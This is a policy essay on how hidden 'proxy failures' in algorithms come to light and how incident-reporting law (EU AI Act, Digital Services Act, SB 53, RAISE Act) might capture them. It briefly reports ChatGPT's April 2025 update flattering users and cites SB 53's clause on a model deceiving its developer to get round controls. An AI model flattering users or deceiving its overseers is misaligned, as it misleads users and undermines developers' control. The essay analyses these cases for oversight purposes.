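| Algorithm | Release | Problem or system becomes public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association | February 2022 | May 2023 | The association announced its closure two days later |
| Pittsburgh's predictive policing pilot | February 2017 | October 2018 | The city said in June 2020 that the pilot had ended, and banned the practice that September |
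| Takaful, which selects families for cash assistance in Jordan | May 2019 | June 2023 | Still in use when the study appeared |

All three systems ran for more than a year before the public learned of the problem. Tessa, which closed within days of the problem becoming public, had made its advice available to users for 15 months. An activist posted screenshots of the advice soon after the broadcaster NPR reported that the association was replacing its helpline staff with the chatbot. Takaful is the most similar to the cost score, since it uses 57 social and economic indicators to judge who is poor. The government would not disclose all the indicators, and Human Rights Watch had to interview residents to find out how the system affected them.

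Consumer products were abandoned sooner than algorithms that organisations used on people who might not know about them. That fits the contrast between ChatGPT's users and patients with a hidden risk score. But Johnson and colleagues chose well-documented campaigns and stopped adding cases when they found no new themes, so their 24 out of 40 can't be read as the success rate of campaigns in general.

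### Who investigates after an incident

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) covers many more cases. It draws on the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies that volunteers compile mainly from news stories. A language model processed the entries and linked articles for 1,060 incidents and labelled what was done afterwards and by whom.

The model found an investigation in 357 incidents. Regulators and other government bodies took part in 220 of these, media organisations in 77, AI companies in 72 and academics in about six. There were lawsuits or other formal legal complaints in 176 incidents.

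Academics account for a very small share of these figures, although academic audits provided some of the best diagnoses of proxy failures. This is probably partly because the study covers responses to incidents. An audit like the one by Obermeyer and colleagues reveals a harm that nobody had reported, so it may be the start of an incident rather than a response to one. The same is true of some investigative journalism. Regulators' large share is therefore weak evidence about who detects harm.

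The model's labels also contain errors. When checked against human coders, the model was right about the action 87% of the time and about who took it 79% of the time. The difference between 77 and 72 is too small to be meaningful, but regulators probably do lead within this repository.

The published figures on how often several groups investigated the same incident are hard to reconcile. Xiao and colleagues report that 127 investigations involved more than one kind of group. But their counts for the separate groups add up to about 402, only 45 more than the number of incidents with an investigation. At most 45 investigations could have involved a second group, unless the two sets of figures use different definitions.

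Only 47 of the 1,060 incidents (4%) led someone to discontinue a product or feature. Studies of abandoned systems therefore describe an unusual minority of the harms that reach the news.

Operators seldom explain what went wrong. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, whose founders took aviation safety records as their model. Specialist investigators write aviation reports, whereas this database depends mostly on news stories. In 2023 its editors began to label official responses from developers and users of AI systems. They had labelled 163 reports on 48 incidents, but only five of those reports were direct, official responses, and none of the five had enough technical detail for other developers to learn much.

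Knowing who was responsible did not seem to make a response more likely. The same organisation had built and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a labelled response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, most of them deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the total and 29% of those with a response. In the deepfake cases, editors had largely labelled the reactions of victims, schools and legislators. The percentages rest on 48 incidents and inconsistent labelling, so they are weak evidence about what makes companies respond. The shortage of technical explanations is clearer, and it means a diagnosis usually has to come from someone other than the operator, or from an operator under pressure.

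The four studies can't simply be added together, because some of their cases overlap. Redden and colleagues and Johnson and colleagues both include the Dutch welfare fraud system SyRI and the policing software PredPol, and Johnson and colleagues also searched the two databases that the other studies used.

### From a harm to a database entry

Anyone can submit an incident to the AIAAIC repository or the AI Incident Database, and editors review submissions before publishing them, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). In May 2024 the two held 905 and 657 incidents. The AI Incident Database has since grown to 1,460, by the count of Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They describe six filters that a harm has to pass before it becomes an entry:

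1. **Detection:** the harm happens and is detectable.
2. **Attribution:** someone recognises it as a failure of AI.
3. **Recording:** someone makes a record, and the record survives.
4. **Disclosure:** the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. **Capture:** the database picks up the report.
6. **Scope:** the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

One example is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. An applicant who lives there receives an ordinary refusal and has no reason to suspect a pattern. A debt adviser with many clients from the area might notice one, but she could easily blame the refusals on their low incomes. If she suspects the model, she needs records of other applications, which the bank may have deleted. An analyst at the bank might have the records but be unable to share them. No applicant has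 lost enough to justify the cost of a lawsuit.

Even if a local newspaper hears of the problem, the AI Incident Database may not record it. The database relies on contributors, most of whom submit articles they happen to read, and few of those articles are in languages other than English. Its editors also look for distinct events, and a pattern of refusals over several years has no obvious date. The bank may eventually replace the model for other reasons without anyone ever identifying the harm.

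A harm reaches the database only if it passes all six filters, so moderate differences at each filter can produce a large difference in the final record. As an invented example, if dramatic accidents had a 90% chance of passing each filter, 53% of them would reach the database. If diffuse harms had a 50% chance at each filter, only 1.6% would, which is a 34-fold difference.

The database is also biased towards well-known companies, since a small lender would attract less attention than Google for the same mistake. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study that compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, warns that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking organisations.

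To test what the databases miss, Mengesha and colleagues asked how many chatbot conversations in the United States about suicide or self-harm included a reply that encouraged it or failed to discourage it. For 2024, they found two matching incidents in the AI Incident Database, both of them suicides. By combining OpenAI's figures on such conversations with data on chatbot use, they estimated that there were about 2.4 million harmful conversations that year. This estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's, so it could be far off. But even if the true number were much lower, the database would still record a few deaths and miss almost all of the harmful replies.

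More entries don't always mean more incidents. A second source, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), collects news stories automatically. It had 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and articles about general trends.

Changes over time are just as easy to misread. The estimated number of harmful conversations rose to 4 million in 2025, but all conversations about suicide or self-harm rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to about 33%. Someone who saw only the rising number of harmful conversations might conclude that chatbots were getting worse at handling the subject.

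*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) points out that databases usually date an incident by its first report, which can come days or months after the event. It estimates the typical delay and uses this to correct recent counts. This method could work for car crashes but is much less promising for proxy failures, because the delay can last years and a correction based on reported incidents cannot account for those that nobody reports.

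### Why two lists cannot reveal the hidden total

Statisticians can sometimes use two incomplete lists of cases to estimate how many cases are missing from both. This method, capture-recapture, comes largely from ecology, as *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* explains. Biologists catch some animals, tag and release them, then catch a second group. If a quarter of the second group have tags, the first catch probably included about a quarter of the population. Epidemiologists apply the same reasoning to lists of patients.

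If n₁ cases are on the first list, n₂ are on the second and m are on both, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose a country has 400 proxy failures. Reporters have found 100 of them, and regulators, working separately, have found 80. Reporters found a quarter of all failures, so about a quarter of the regulators' cases, or 20, should be on both lists. The formula gives 100 × 80 / 20 = 400, the true total. Together the two lists contain 160 different cases, so 240 remain hidden.

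Now suppose the regulators find only 40 cases independently, 10 of which reporters have also found, and take another 40 from newspaper stories. They still have 80 cases, but 50 are on both lists, so the formula gives 100 × 80 / 50 = 160. Together the lists contain 130 different cases, so the estimate implies that 30 are hidden, when the real number is 270.

The formula fails because it assumes that a case's presence on one list does not affect its chance of being on the other. When one channel uncovers an algorithmic harm, others often follow it. The Canadian inquiry into Clearview AI followed press reports, and a Senate report on Medicare insurers repeatedly cited STAT's reporters. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* describes a similar problem with registers of deaths at work in Norway. When the police and labour inspectors know about a death, the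 doctor who certifies it has probably heard that it was work-related, so the registers are likely to overlap more than independent ones would.

The estimate can also be too high if regulators keep their inquiries confidential, because reporters may then miss those cases and the overlap will be small. But Redden and colleagues found press coverage alongside nearly every critical review, so an estimate from public cases is more likely to be too low.

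Researchers can reduce the problem by merging lists that depend on each other. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* combined two closely linked official sources of death records and compared the result with church records. Researchers could likewise merge cases of algorithmic harm from newspapers, regulators and courts, but they would need to compare the result with a list that does not depend on publicity. Operators' internal records might serve, if outsiders could see them. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor draw on much the same news stories, which would make them poor substitutes.

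A third list would help to test whether the first two are independent, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three. But even with more lists, the basic formula assumes that every case is about equally easy to find. Reporters and regulators are both likely to miss a cost score that quietly ranks patients too low, so even two independent lists would mainly give an estimate of visible failures. There is currently no sound way to calculate how many proxy failures remain hidden.

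### Cases by channel

The table compares the main cases by how they came to light. It includes Robodebt as a borderline case and leaves out COMPAS and Idaho's care budgets because the evidence did not establish that a proxy was at fault. "Time to publication" runs from deployment to the first public account of the problem described earlier, and some periods are approximate. For Epic's sepsis model, the period starts from the 2017 launch date that Johnson and colleagues give.

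| Case | Main channel | Who detected it | Who diagnosed it | Access needed | Time to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare-cost algorithm | Academic audit | Researchers | The same researchers | A hospital's scores, model inputs and health records | Launch date unknown; at least 4 years |
| Epic sepsis model | Academic audit | Researchers at a hospital using it | The same researchers, in part | Scores and patient records | About 4 years |
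| Twitter's engagement ranking | Academic audit | Researchers | Nobody fully | Volunteers' feeds and Twitter's programming interface | Unknown |
| nH Predict | Journalism, then a lawsuit | Nursing homes, patients and lawyers | Reporters, for the staff targets only | Court files, former staff and internal documents | About 4 years at UnitedHealthcare |
| YouTube's watch-time target | Journalism | A former YouTube engineer | Nobody | Public recommendations | 5 to 6 years |
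| Facebook's MSI metric | Employee disclosure | Facebook's data scientists and a publisher | Facebook's staff, in part | Internal surveys and experiments | Over 3½ years for the internal findings |
| Instagram's engagement features | Lawsuits | Unknown | Nobody has separated the features' effects | Court-ordered disclosure and testimony | Unknown |
| Houston's teacher scores | Lawsuit | Teachers | Nobody tested the proxy | Secret code, plus another measure of teaching | Unknown |
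| ChatGPT's April 2025 update | Complaints and the operator's monitoring | Users and OpenAI; order unknown | OpenAI, provisionally | Training and test records | Within a week |
| England's exam grades | Complaints | Pupils | Anyone who read the published method | The formula and schools' past results | The same day |
| Robodebt (borderline) | Complaints and public criticism | Government lawyers, before launch | Government lawyers, then outside experts | The averaging rule and recipients' pay records | 1 to 2 years |

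Where the dates are known, failures in hidden scores and rankings took three and a half to six years to become public, compared with a week or less for failures in ChatGPT's answers and England's exam grades. The usual delay for hidden systems is probably longer, because the table can't include failures that are still secret.

People could sometimes detect a harm without special access, but they usually needed it to establish the cause firmly. The strongest evidence came from Obermeyer and colleagues and from Facebook's own staff, because both groups could change what an algorithm optimised and compare the results. Of the two, only the academics were free to publish what they found.

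## Defining what must be reported

Facebook's data scientists diagnosed much of the harm from the 2018 ranking change, but no rule on algorithms obliged the company to report it. A reporting regime creates that obligation by defining a trigger, the condition that makes a report compulsory. Many proposals borrow their trigger from medicine and aviation, where a report follows an adverse event. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, argue for this approach to general-purpose AI because many of its risks may become apparent only after deployment. This trigger can miss a proxy failure because there may be no event to report.

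### Four possible triggers

Rules can require a report after a single event, after a set number of complaints, when the measured gap between the proxy and a yardstick grows too large, or on a fixed date.

Event triggers are the most common. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), Wei and Heim reviewed nine safety-critical US industries and found that reporting mandates generally cover severe harm, such as a death in hospital or an aircraft collision. An event has a date, so a deadline can run from it, and a regulator who reads about a crash can check whether a report arrived. But severe events are a small part of what goes wrong. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm.

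Patient B, whom the cost score ranks too low for a care programme, may grow sicker over a year without any single event that marks the harm. Wei and Heim distinguish an "issue", a condition of a system that can lead to harm, from an "incident", an event that did or could have caused harm. By these definitions, the choice of cost as the label is an issue from the day the builders make it. Under rules that cover only incidents, no one would have to report it until a patient came to obvious harm and someone connected that harm to the score.

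Counting incidents is a further problem. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether harm that one model causes to many people is one incident or many. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022), from the organisation behind the AI Incident Database, offers a workable answer. It defines a "variant" as an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same system as a known one. Under that rule, if 5,000 patients were overlooked because of one score, they would be recorded as a single entry with 5,000 cases.

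A complaint trigger suits failures that people can see. Even in cloud services for generative AI, where engineers monitor the systems closely, one study that Sidhu and colleagues cite found that people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. The number of complaints depends on three things, however:

C = N × h × r

The number of complaints a company receives depends on how many users it has, the share of them who come to harm, and the share of harmed users who complain. If a product has a million users, harms 1% of them, and 2% of those harmed complain, the company receives 200 complaints. If it then moves its complaint form to a page that few people find, and only 1% of harmed users complain, it receives 100. A rule that requires a report at 150 complaints would no longer apply, although the harm is the same. Mengesha and colleagues make the general point that raw counts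 mix together exposure, the rate of harm and the tendency to report.

Dividing complaints by the number of users corrects for growth in N but not for changes in r. For patients like B, r is zero, so a trigger based on complaints never operates. A trigger based on complaints to a regulator would also miss most complaints. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency.

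A reporting rule based on measured gaps between groups does not depend on a complaint or a visible event. But someone has to choose a measure, collect the data and decide which groups to compare, and the rule misses any harm that the measure does not cover. Unless the rule also requires the measurement, an operator can avoid reporting a gap by never looking for one.

If reports are due on a fixed date, nobody has to notice a problem before one is required. Requiring the operator to enter either a result or "not measured" would also show readers what went unmeasured. But fixed dates work badly for fast failures. A yearly report each January would have described ChatGPT's flattery of April 2025 more than eight months after OpenAI removed it. Yearly reports also tend to become routine, with operators copying the previous year's text.

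For systems that score or rank people without showing them the result, the fixed date is probably the best basis for reporting, with an extra report whenever a measured gap crosses a threshold. A death or serious injury also needs to trigger a report, because a regulator may have to act within days. Complaint counts are more useful as a reason to investigate than as a condition for a formal report.

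### What current law requires

Most current law on AI incidents defines what must be reported in terms of events. The table shows the main rules in the European Union, California and New York as of late 2026.

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | Main high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
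| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Duties since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Very large online platforms and search engines | Yearly date, and some new features | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

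A provider, in the AI Act, is a company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market. Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that causes one of four kinds of harm, whether directly or not:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
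- serious harm to property or the environment

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page gives providers of high-risk systems at most 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death, and two for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people in several member states. A provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

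The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), adopted in July, amended the Act. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the main obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027. This in effect also postpones Article 73, since it applies only to high-risk systems.

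General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, are subject to a different reporting timetable. Providers of models that pose systemic risk report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. They have 15 days to report serious harm to mental or physical health, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Later that month it sent its first formal requests for information, including some about how providers monitor models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

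The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the systemic risks that arise from the design or use of their services. They must do this at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include negative effects on civic discourse, elections, public health and people's mental well-being. The assessment must consider the design of recommender systems, so the duty applies even when a platform's ranking works as intended.

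California and New York have set their triggers much higher. Sidhu and colleagues report that SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

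California's SB 53 uses "catastrophic" only for risks such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Developers have 15 days to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The final version of the RAISE Act adopts the same definition. An earlier version tied reports to harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage.

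The deception clause is unusual because it can require a report before anyone comes to harm. It shows that legislators are willing to use a trigger other than realised harm when they fear a particular failure enough. Wei and Heim note that since 2023 China has also required companies that offer generative AI services to report illegal content. That rule covers a system's output rather than what the system optimises.

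### What counts as a malfunction

Whether a proxy failure must be reported under the AI Act depends largely on the words "incident or malfunctioning". The Act does not define "incident" on its own. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. It describes a malfunction as a function that does not perform as intended, or a system that falls short of the performance its provider stated in the technical documentation. The Commission invited comments on the draft until November 2025.

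A cost score that predicts cost accurately shows no deviation, but whether it malfunctions depends on what the provider claimed in the documentation. If the provider promised accurate cost forecasts, the score performs as stated. If the provider promised that the score would identify patients with complex health needs, the audit's results suggest that the score does not do so. Two sellers of identical software could therefore have different reporting duties, and both would have a reason to promise only cost forecasts.

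The draft's examples are broader than its definitions. They include a recruitment system that discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and a credit score that excludes residents of certain neighbourhoods. Either system could be doing what its builders trained it to do. The draft also says the distinction between incidents and malfunctions should not be strict, so a regulator who wanted to include proxy failures would have some support in the text.

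Such ambiguity tends to favour companies that would rather not report. Wei and Heim cite research on US car makers, whose duty to hand over documents about safety defects was unclear. Manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety, and in one case later recalled vehicles for the disputed problem. Wei and Heim also cite a study of US data breach laws, some of which exempted encrypted data. Companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

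### Three past cases under these laws

Suppose that all these laws had been in force when the healthcare-cost algorithm, Facebook's 2018 ranking change and the GPT-4o update caused harm, and that each operator did business in the places concerned. Under the AI Act, a report is due only if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Does the duty to report cover the system?
2. Was there an incident or a malfunction?
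3. Did it lead to one of the listed harms?
4. Did the provider know?

The healthcare-cost algorithm might count as high-risk if a public hospital uses its score to allocate places, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. If the software instead counts as a medical device, Article 73 requires the provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights, and the rules for devices cover other harm. Whether the algorithm malfunctioned depends on its documentation.

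Proving harm to health would be difficult. The draft guidance treats a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. Obermeyer and colleagues did not show this for any individual patient. Arguing that rights were breached is more promising, because EU law prohibits racial discrimination in healthcare and the draft covers breaches that significantly affect protected rights on a large scale. The manufacturer could reply that forecasting cost serves a legitimate aim, and a court might have to decide.

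Even if every other answer was yes, the reporting period would have started only when the manufacturer became aware of the problem. Nothing in the published record shows that it knew before the researchers made contact. A report might have been due within 15 days of that contact, but by then the audit had detected and diagnosed the failure. The report could still have warned authorities in other countries, though that is a much smaller benefit than finding the failure in the first place.

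The Act's high-risk list includes education, employment and credit, but not the ranking of social media posts, so it does not cover Facebook's ranking change. The AI Office oversees AI systems built into very large platforms, but that does not make them high-risk. Even if the Act had covered the ranking system, its harms would have been hard to fit into the definition of a serious incident. The draft guidance mentions the functioning of democratic institutions as a collective interest when it discusses widespread infringements, but adds that an infringement is reportable only if it is also a serious incident.

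Under the Digital Services Act, Facebook would have had to carry out a risk assessment every year, and probably also before the launch in January 2018. The next one would have come after the user surveys of summer 2018 and the internal memo on outrage. Facebook would have had to consider whether its ranking affected civic discourse, but the law does not specify how to measure that effect. The company could have discussed the risk in general terms, listed its safety teams and left out the survey results. A regulator unaware of the surveys would have had no reason to ask for them.

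If GPT-4o counts as a model with systemic risk, whether OpenAI had to report the update depends on whether it led to serious harm. The new version departed from OpenAI's published principles, and the company had expected only a subtle change, which both suggest a malfunction. The draft guidance, written for high-risk systems but based on the same definition, counts a psychological disease as serious if it impairs significant life activities. OpenAI's post-mortems mention no death or serious illness, so on those facts it did not have to report the update. It would have had to if it had learned of a user who fell seriously ill and had reason to think the update was a likely cause.

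| Case | EU AI Act | Digital Services Act | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare-cost algorithm | Arguably, but only after the audit | No | No |
| Facebook's 2018 ranking change | No | Yes, yearly and probably before launch | No |
| GPT-4o update | Only if OpenAI learned of serious harm | No, unless the Commission had designated ChatGPT | No |

The two state laws would not have required a report in any of these cases. The healthcare score and Facebook's ranking system were not frontier models, and ChatGPT's flattery was neither a catastrophe nor an attempt to deceive OpenAI. Legislators deliberately wrote the laws for rarer and more extreme dangers, so reports under them are unlikely to reveal proxy failures.

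### Is existing sector law enough?

Hospitals, banks and schools already have regulators, and companies reasonably object to reporting the same problem twice. Article 73 of the AI Act partly avoids this duplication. Providers of listed high-risk systems have to report only breaches of fundamental rights if other EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on them. Sector mandates can also produce many reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers with a legal duty to report submit 90% of the reports in the US medicines regulator's central database.

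Sector rules tend to assume that something has broken. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which the Commission's draft quotes, defines an incident mainly as a malfunction or a deterioration in a device's characteristics or performance. But an algorithm that uses cost as a proxy for medical need can leave out sick patients for years without malfunctioning or deteriorating. Coverage within a sector can also be poor. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describes efforts to report AI incidents in US healthcare as fragmented and inconsistent.

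The reply is weaker as an argument for a separate AI regime, because a general AI regulator would have to learn how to measure illness, which a health regulator already knows how to do. It may be better to add questions about proxies to the reports that hospitals and device makers already submit, and to create new reports only where no sector regulator exists.

### A numerical threshold

A measured-gap trigger can be precise enough to leave much less room for argument over what "malfunction" means. One version compares two groups of people who received the same score. Let *a* be the average on the yardstick in the group with the higher average and *b* the average in the other group. A report is due if

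(a − b) − 2 × SE > t × b

where t is the threshold and SE is the standard error of the difference. Subtracting twice the standard error makes it unlikely that chance alone will require a report.

At the hospital's enrolment threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, so a − b is 1.0. Take t as 10%, a figure chosen purely for illustration, so that t × b is 0.38. The standard error depends on how many patients have that score and how much they vary. Suppose there are 260 Black and 1,220 White patients, and that the standard deviation in each group is 2.5 conditions. Then

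SE = √(2.5²/260 + 2.5²/1,220) ≈ 0.17

The left side is 1.0 − 0.34 = 0.66. That exceeds 0.38, so the hospital must report.

Whether a report is due depends on both the threshold and the number of patients. At a threshold of 20%, t × b would be 0.76, and no report would be due even though the observed gap is 26%. A small clinic with 20 Black and 90 White patients at that score would have a standard error of about 0.62, which would put the left side below zero. Small operators could easily have a serious gap and never have to report it. The seller could solve this by pooling its customers' results, much as the manufacturer did when it repeated the audit on 3.7 million patients.

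Nothing in the audit justifies a threshold of 10%. A regulator could base the threshold on consequences instead, since Obermeyer and colleagues translated gaps in blood pressure and blood sugar into estimated differences in mortality. The regulator would also have to specify which groups to compare. Comparing patients by race was right in that hospital, but it might miss patient B, whose costs are low because B lives far from the clinic. A sensible rule would require comparisons wherever there is a known reason for the proxy to understate need, such as distance, income or language.

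The formula cannot detect a failure that affects everyone equally. ChatGPT's April 2025 update, for example, could have flattered all groups to the same degree. To catch such failures, the rule must compare results over time and require a report if the proxy improves while the yardstick worsens by more than twice its standard error. In that case, a report would have been due if user approval rose while specialists' ratings for candour fell by more than that margin. OpenAI was not measuring sycophancy before it released updates, so the rule would have worked only if the company had also been required to measure it.

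#### Would reports flood in?

A critic could object that every operator would have to report, because every proxy is imperfect. According to the Commission's draft guidance, Article 73 is limited to serious incidents for a similar reason, to spare authorities information that requires no action. Wei and Heim also warn that low thresholds can flood a reporting system.

The threshold limits the number of reports by excluding small and uncertain gaps. Requiring one entry per system, with affected people counted inside it, limits the number further. The amount of supporting documentation can also vary with the severity of the incident, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends. Suppose 5,000 systems each submit a short yearly entry that takes half an hour to read. Reading them all would take 2,500 hours, which is less than two full-time jobs. If a tenth of the systems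 cross the threshold and each of those needs 40 hours of attention, that adds 20,000 hours, or about 12 more jobs, and a national regulator could afford the total.

These figures are invented, and the true number of systems could be many times higher. The California report argues that adverse event reporting is cheap partly because companies incur costs only when something goes wrong, whereas reporting a measured gap requires them to collect data beforehand. False alarms are also a problem. An operator that makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one. Reporting rules would probably have to start with large systems in a few sectors where yardsticks already exist, and leave out many smaller systems that do harm.

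#### Would firms optimise the yardstick?

Once a measure determines who must report, organisations have a reason to manipulate it. A hospital could narrow the measured gap without improving anyone's health by recording more conditions for White patients. If their average rose from 3.8 to 4.6 while Black patients' stayed at 4.8, the gap would fall to about 4%, well below the illustrative threshold.

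A reporting test is harder to game if it includes a second measure with different weaknesses, such as blood pressure. A hospital that had merely changed its coding would still show a gap in blood pressure, because extra diagnoses on a form do not change it. A regulator could keep one measure fixed, to allow comparison between years, and choose the other after the year has ended. Some optimisation for the test would be welcome, since a seller that retrained its model to predict chronic conditions in order to pass would be making roughly the change that the audit recommended.

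This reply works best in medicine. A social media company has no equivalent of a blood test, and its survey results depend heavily on how it words the questions and whom it asks. If two measures come from the same survey, the company can influence both at once. For such systems, the reported figures would need outside checks before anyone relied on them.

### What the report should contain

Most existing forms would record a proxy failure badly even if the law required a report. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* compares the AI Incident Database with the AIAAIC repository and finds only six compatible fields: an identifier, a title, a description, a date, the deployer and the developer. None of these fields is specifically for recording what the system optimises.

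Official and proposed forms contain more detail. Sidhu and colleagues compare three, from the Commission, the OECD and CSET. The Commission asks providers what went wrong with the system, and the seller of an accurate cost score could truthfully answer that nothing did. Its questions about who was harmed focus on users, and Patient B is not a user because the hospital operates the software. The OECD's framework covers a wider range of people, as well as the context in which an operator used the system. CSET's adds whether the harm can be remedied and how often it occurs.

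Sidhu and colleagues propose their own form, which has several features worth keeping. Reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, describe non-users who were harmed, and can add to an initial report later. But the form defines an incident's end as the date when the system returned to normal functioning, and the cost score functioned normally throughout. The form's list of suspected causes includes data, the model and the deployment context, but not the choice of target.

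A form for proxy failures therefore needs some fields of its own. The sample below uses the audit's figures. The row on refused changes is invented, because the published record does not include the changes the manufacturer refused.

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| System and operators | Risk score for a care management programme; names of the seller and the hospital |
| Proxy | Total medical cost in the coming year (known) |
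| Intended goal | To find patients with complex health needs; attach the programme description |
| Yardsticks | Active chronic conditions in the same year; blood pressure and blood sugar |
| Results by group | At the 97th percentile of the score: Black patients 4.8 conditions, White patients 3.8 (known) |
| Known divergences | Equally ill Black patients cost less; some conditions may be undiagnosed |
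| People affected | 49,618 in the data; number wrongly left out unknown |
| Changes under test | A label combining health and cost, which cut the excess of conditions by 84% on stored data |
| Changes considered and refused | Avoidable cost as the label; refused because customers wanted forecasts of total cost |
| Next report | In 12 months, or before any change of label |

The entry for the intended goal should quote a document written before the failure came to light. Otherwise an operator could describe whatever the system achieves as its intended goal. It would also help to fix a precise question now for the following year's report. Mengesha and colleagues suggest specifying who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. Here the question might be how many of the patients whom the software scored had at least five chronic conditions and fell below the enrolment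 threshold in a year.

The row on refused changes would probably be the most valuable, and companies would resist it most. In Facebook's case, it would have recorded Zuckerberg's opposition in April 2020 to a broad launch of the downstream MSI change, and the condition that fixes should not materially reduce the metric. A regulator could have read this more than a year before the Wall Street Journal published its articles. The row would also help distinguish a mistake from a deliberate trade-off.

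One objection is that compulsory reporting would stop candid research. If staff know that a regulator will read about every rejected proposal, they may make fewer proposals, or make them without putting them in writing. After Haugen's disclosures, Meta's executives discussed doing less research, and compulsory reporting could have the same effect on companies that have never had a leak.

A duty to measure removes part of the incentive not to measure, because a company can no longer protect itself by not knowing. Regulators can also limit how they use reports. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary scheme for pilots and other staff, removes names and mostly keeps reports from being used in enforcement. It has received more than two million reports since 1975, according to Wei and Heim. On this model, an operator that promptly reported a gap and began to correct it could avoid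 a fine for the gap, but an operator that hid one could still be fined.

Aviation may be a poor guide to technology companies, however. Wei and Heim describe a similar scheme for US railways, which only 23 of about 800 companies joined. They also find that systems rarely succeed in combining learning with punishment, because the two aims call for opposite designs. A promise of leniency would not bind private plaintiffs unless the law said so, and a row listing refused fixes would be very useful to their lawyers. A rule can make a hospital count chronic conditions every year, but it cannot make staff curious, and Facebook's most useful studies came from staff who looked into something that nobody had required them to measure.

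## Deciding who may look, who may report and who receives the report

An operator that has to file a yearly report writes the report itself, so someone else has to be able to check it, and staff who know that it is wrong need a safe way to say so. Researchers, auditors, employees and the people an algorithm affects each see a different part of a proxy failure, and current law gives each of them only some of the rights they would need.

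### Researchers and the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from very large online platforms and search engines. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, published by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes. For publicly accessible data, such as public posts, a researcher applies directly to the platform. For other data, a national regulator vets the researcher and then sends the platform a request.

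The vetted route is more useful for studying a ranking algorithm. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, a research centre in Berlin, it can cover personalised recommendation histories and internal documentation. Milli and colleagues had to recruit 806 volunteers to see what Twitter's algorithm chose. With recommendation histories, researchers could study many more people, and internal documents might include experiments in which the platform changed its ranking. Researchers would still have to survey users to measure satisfaction.

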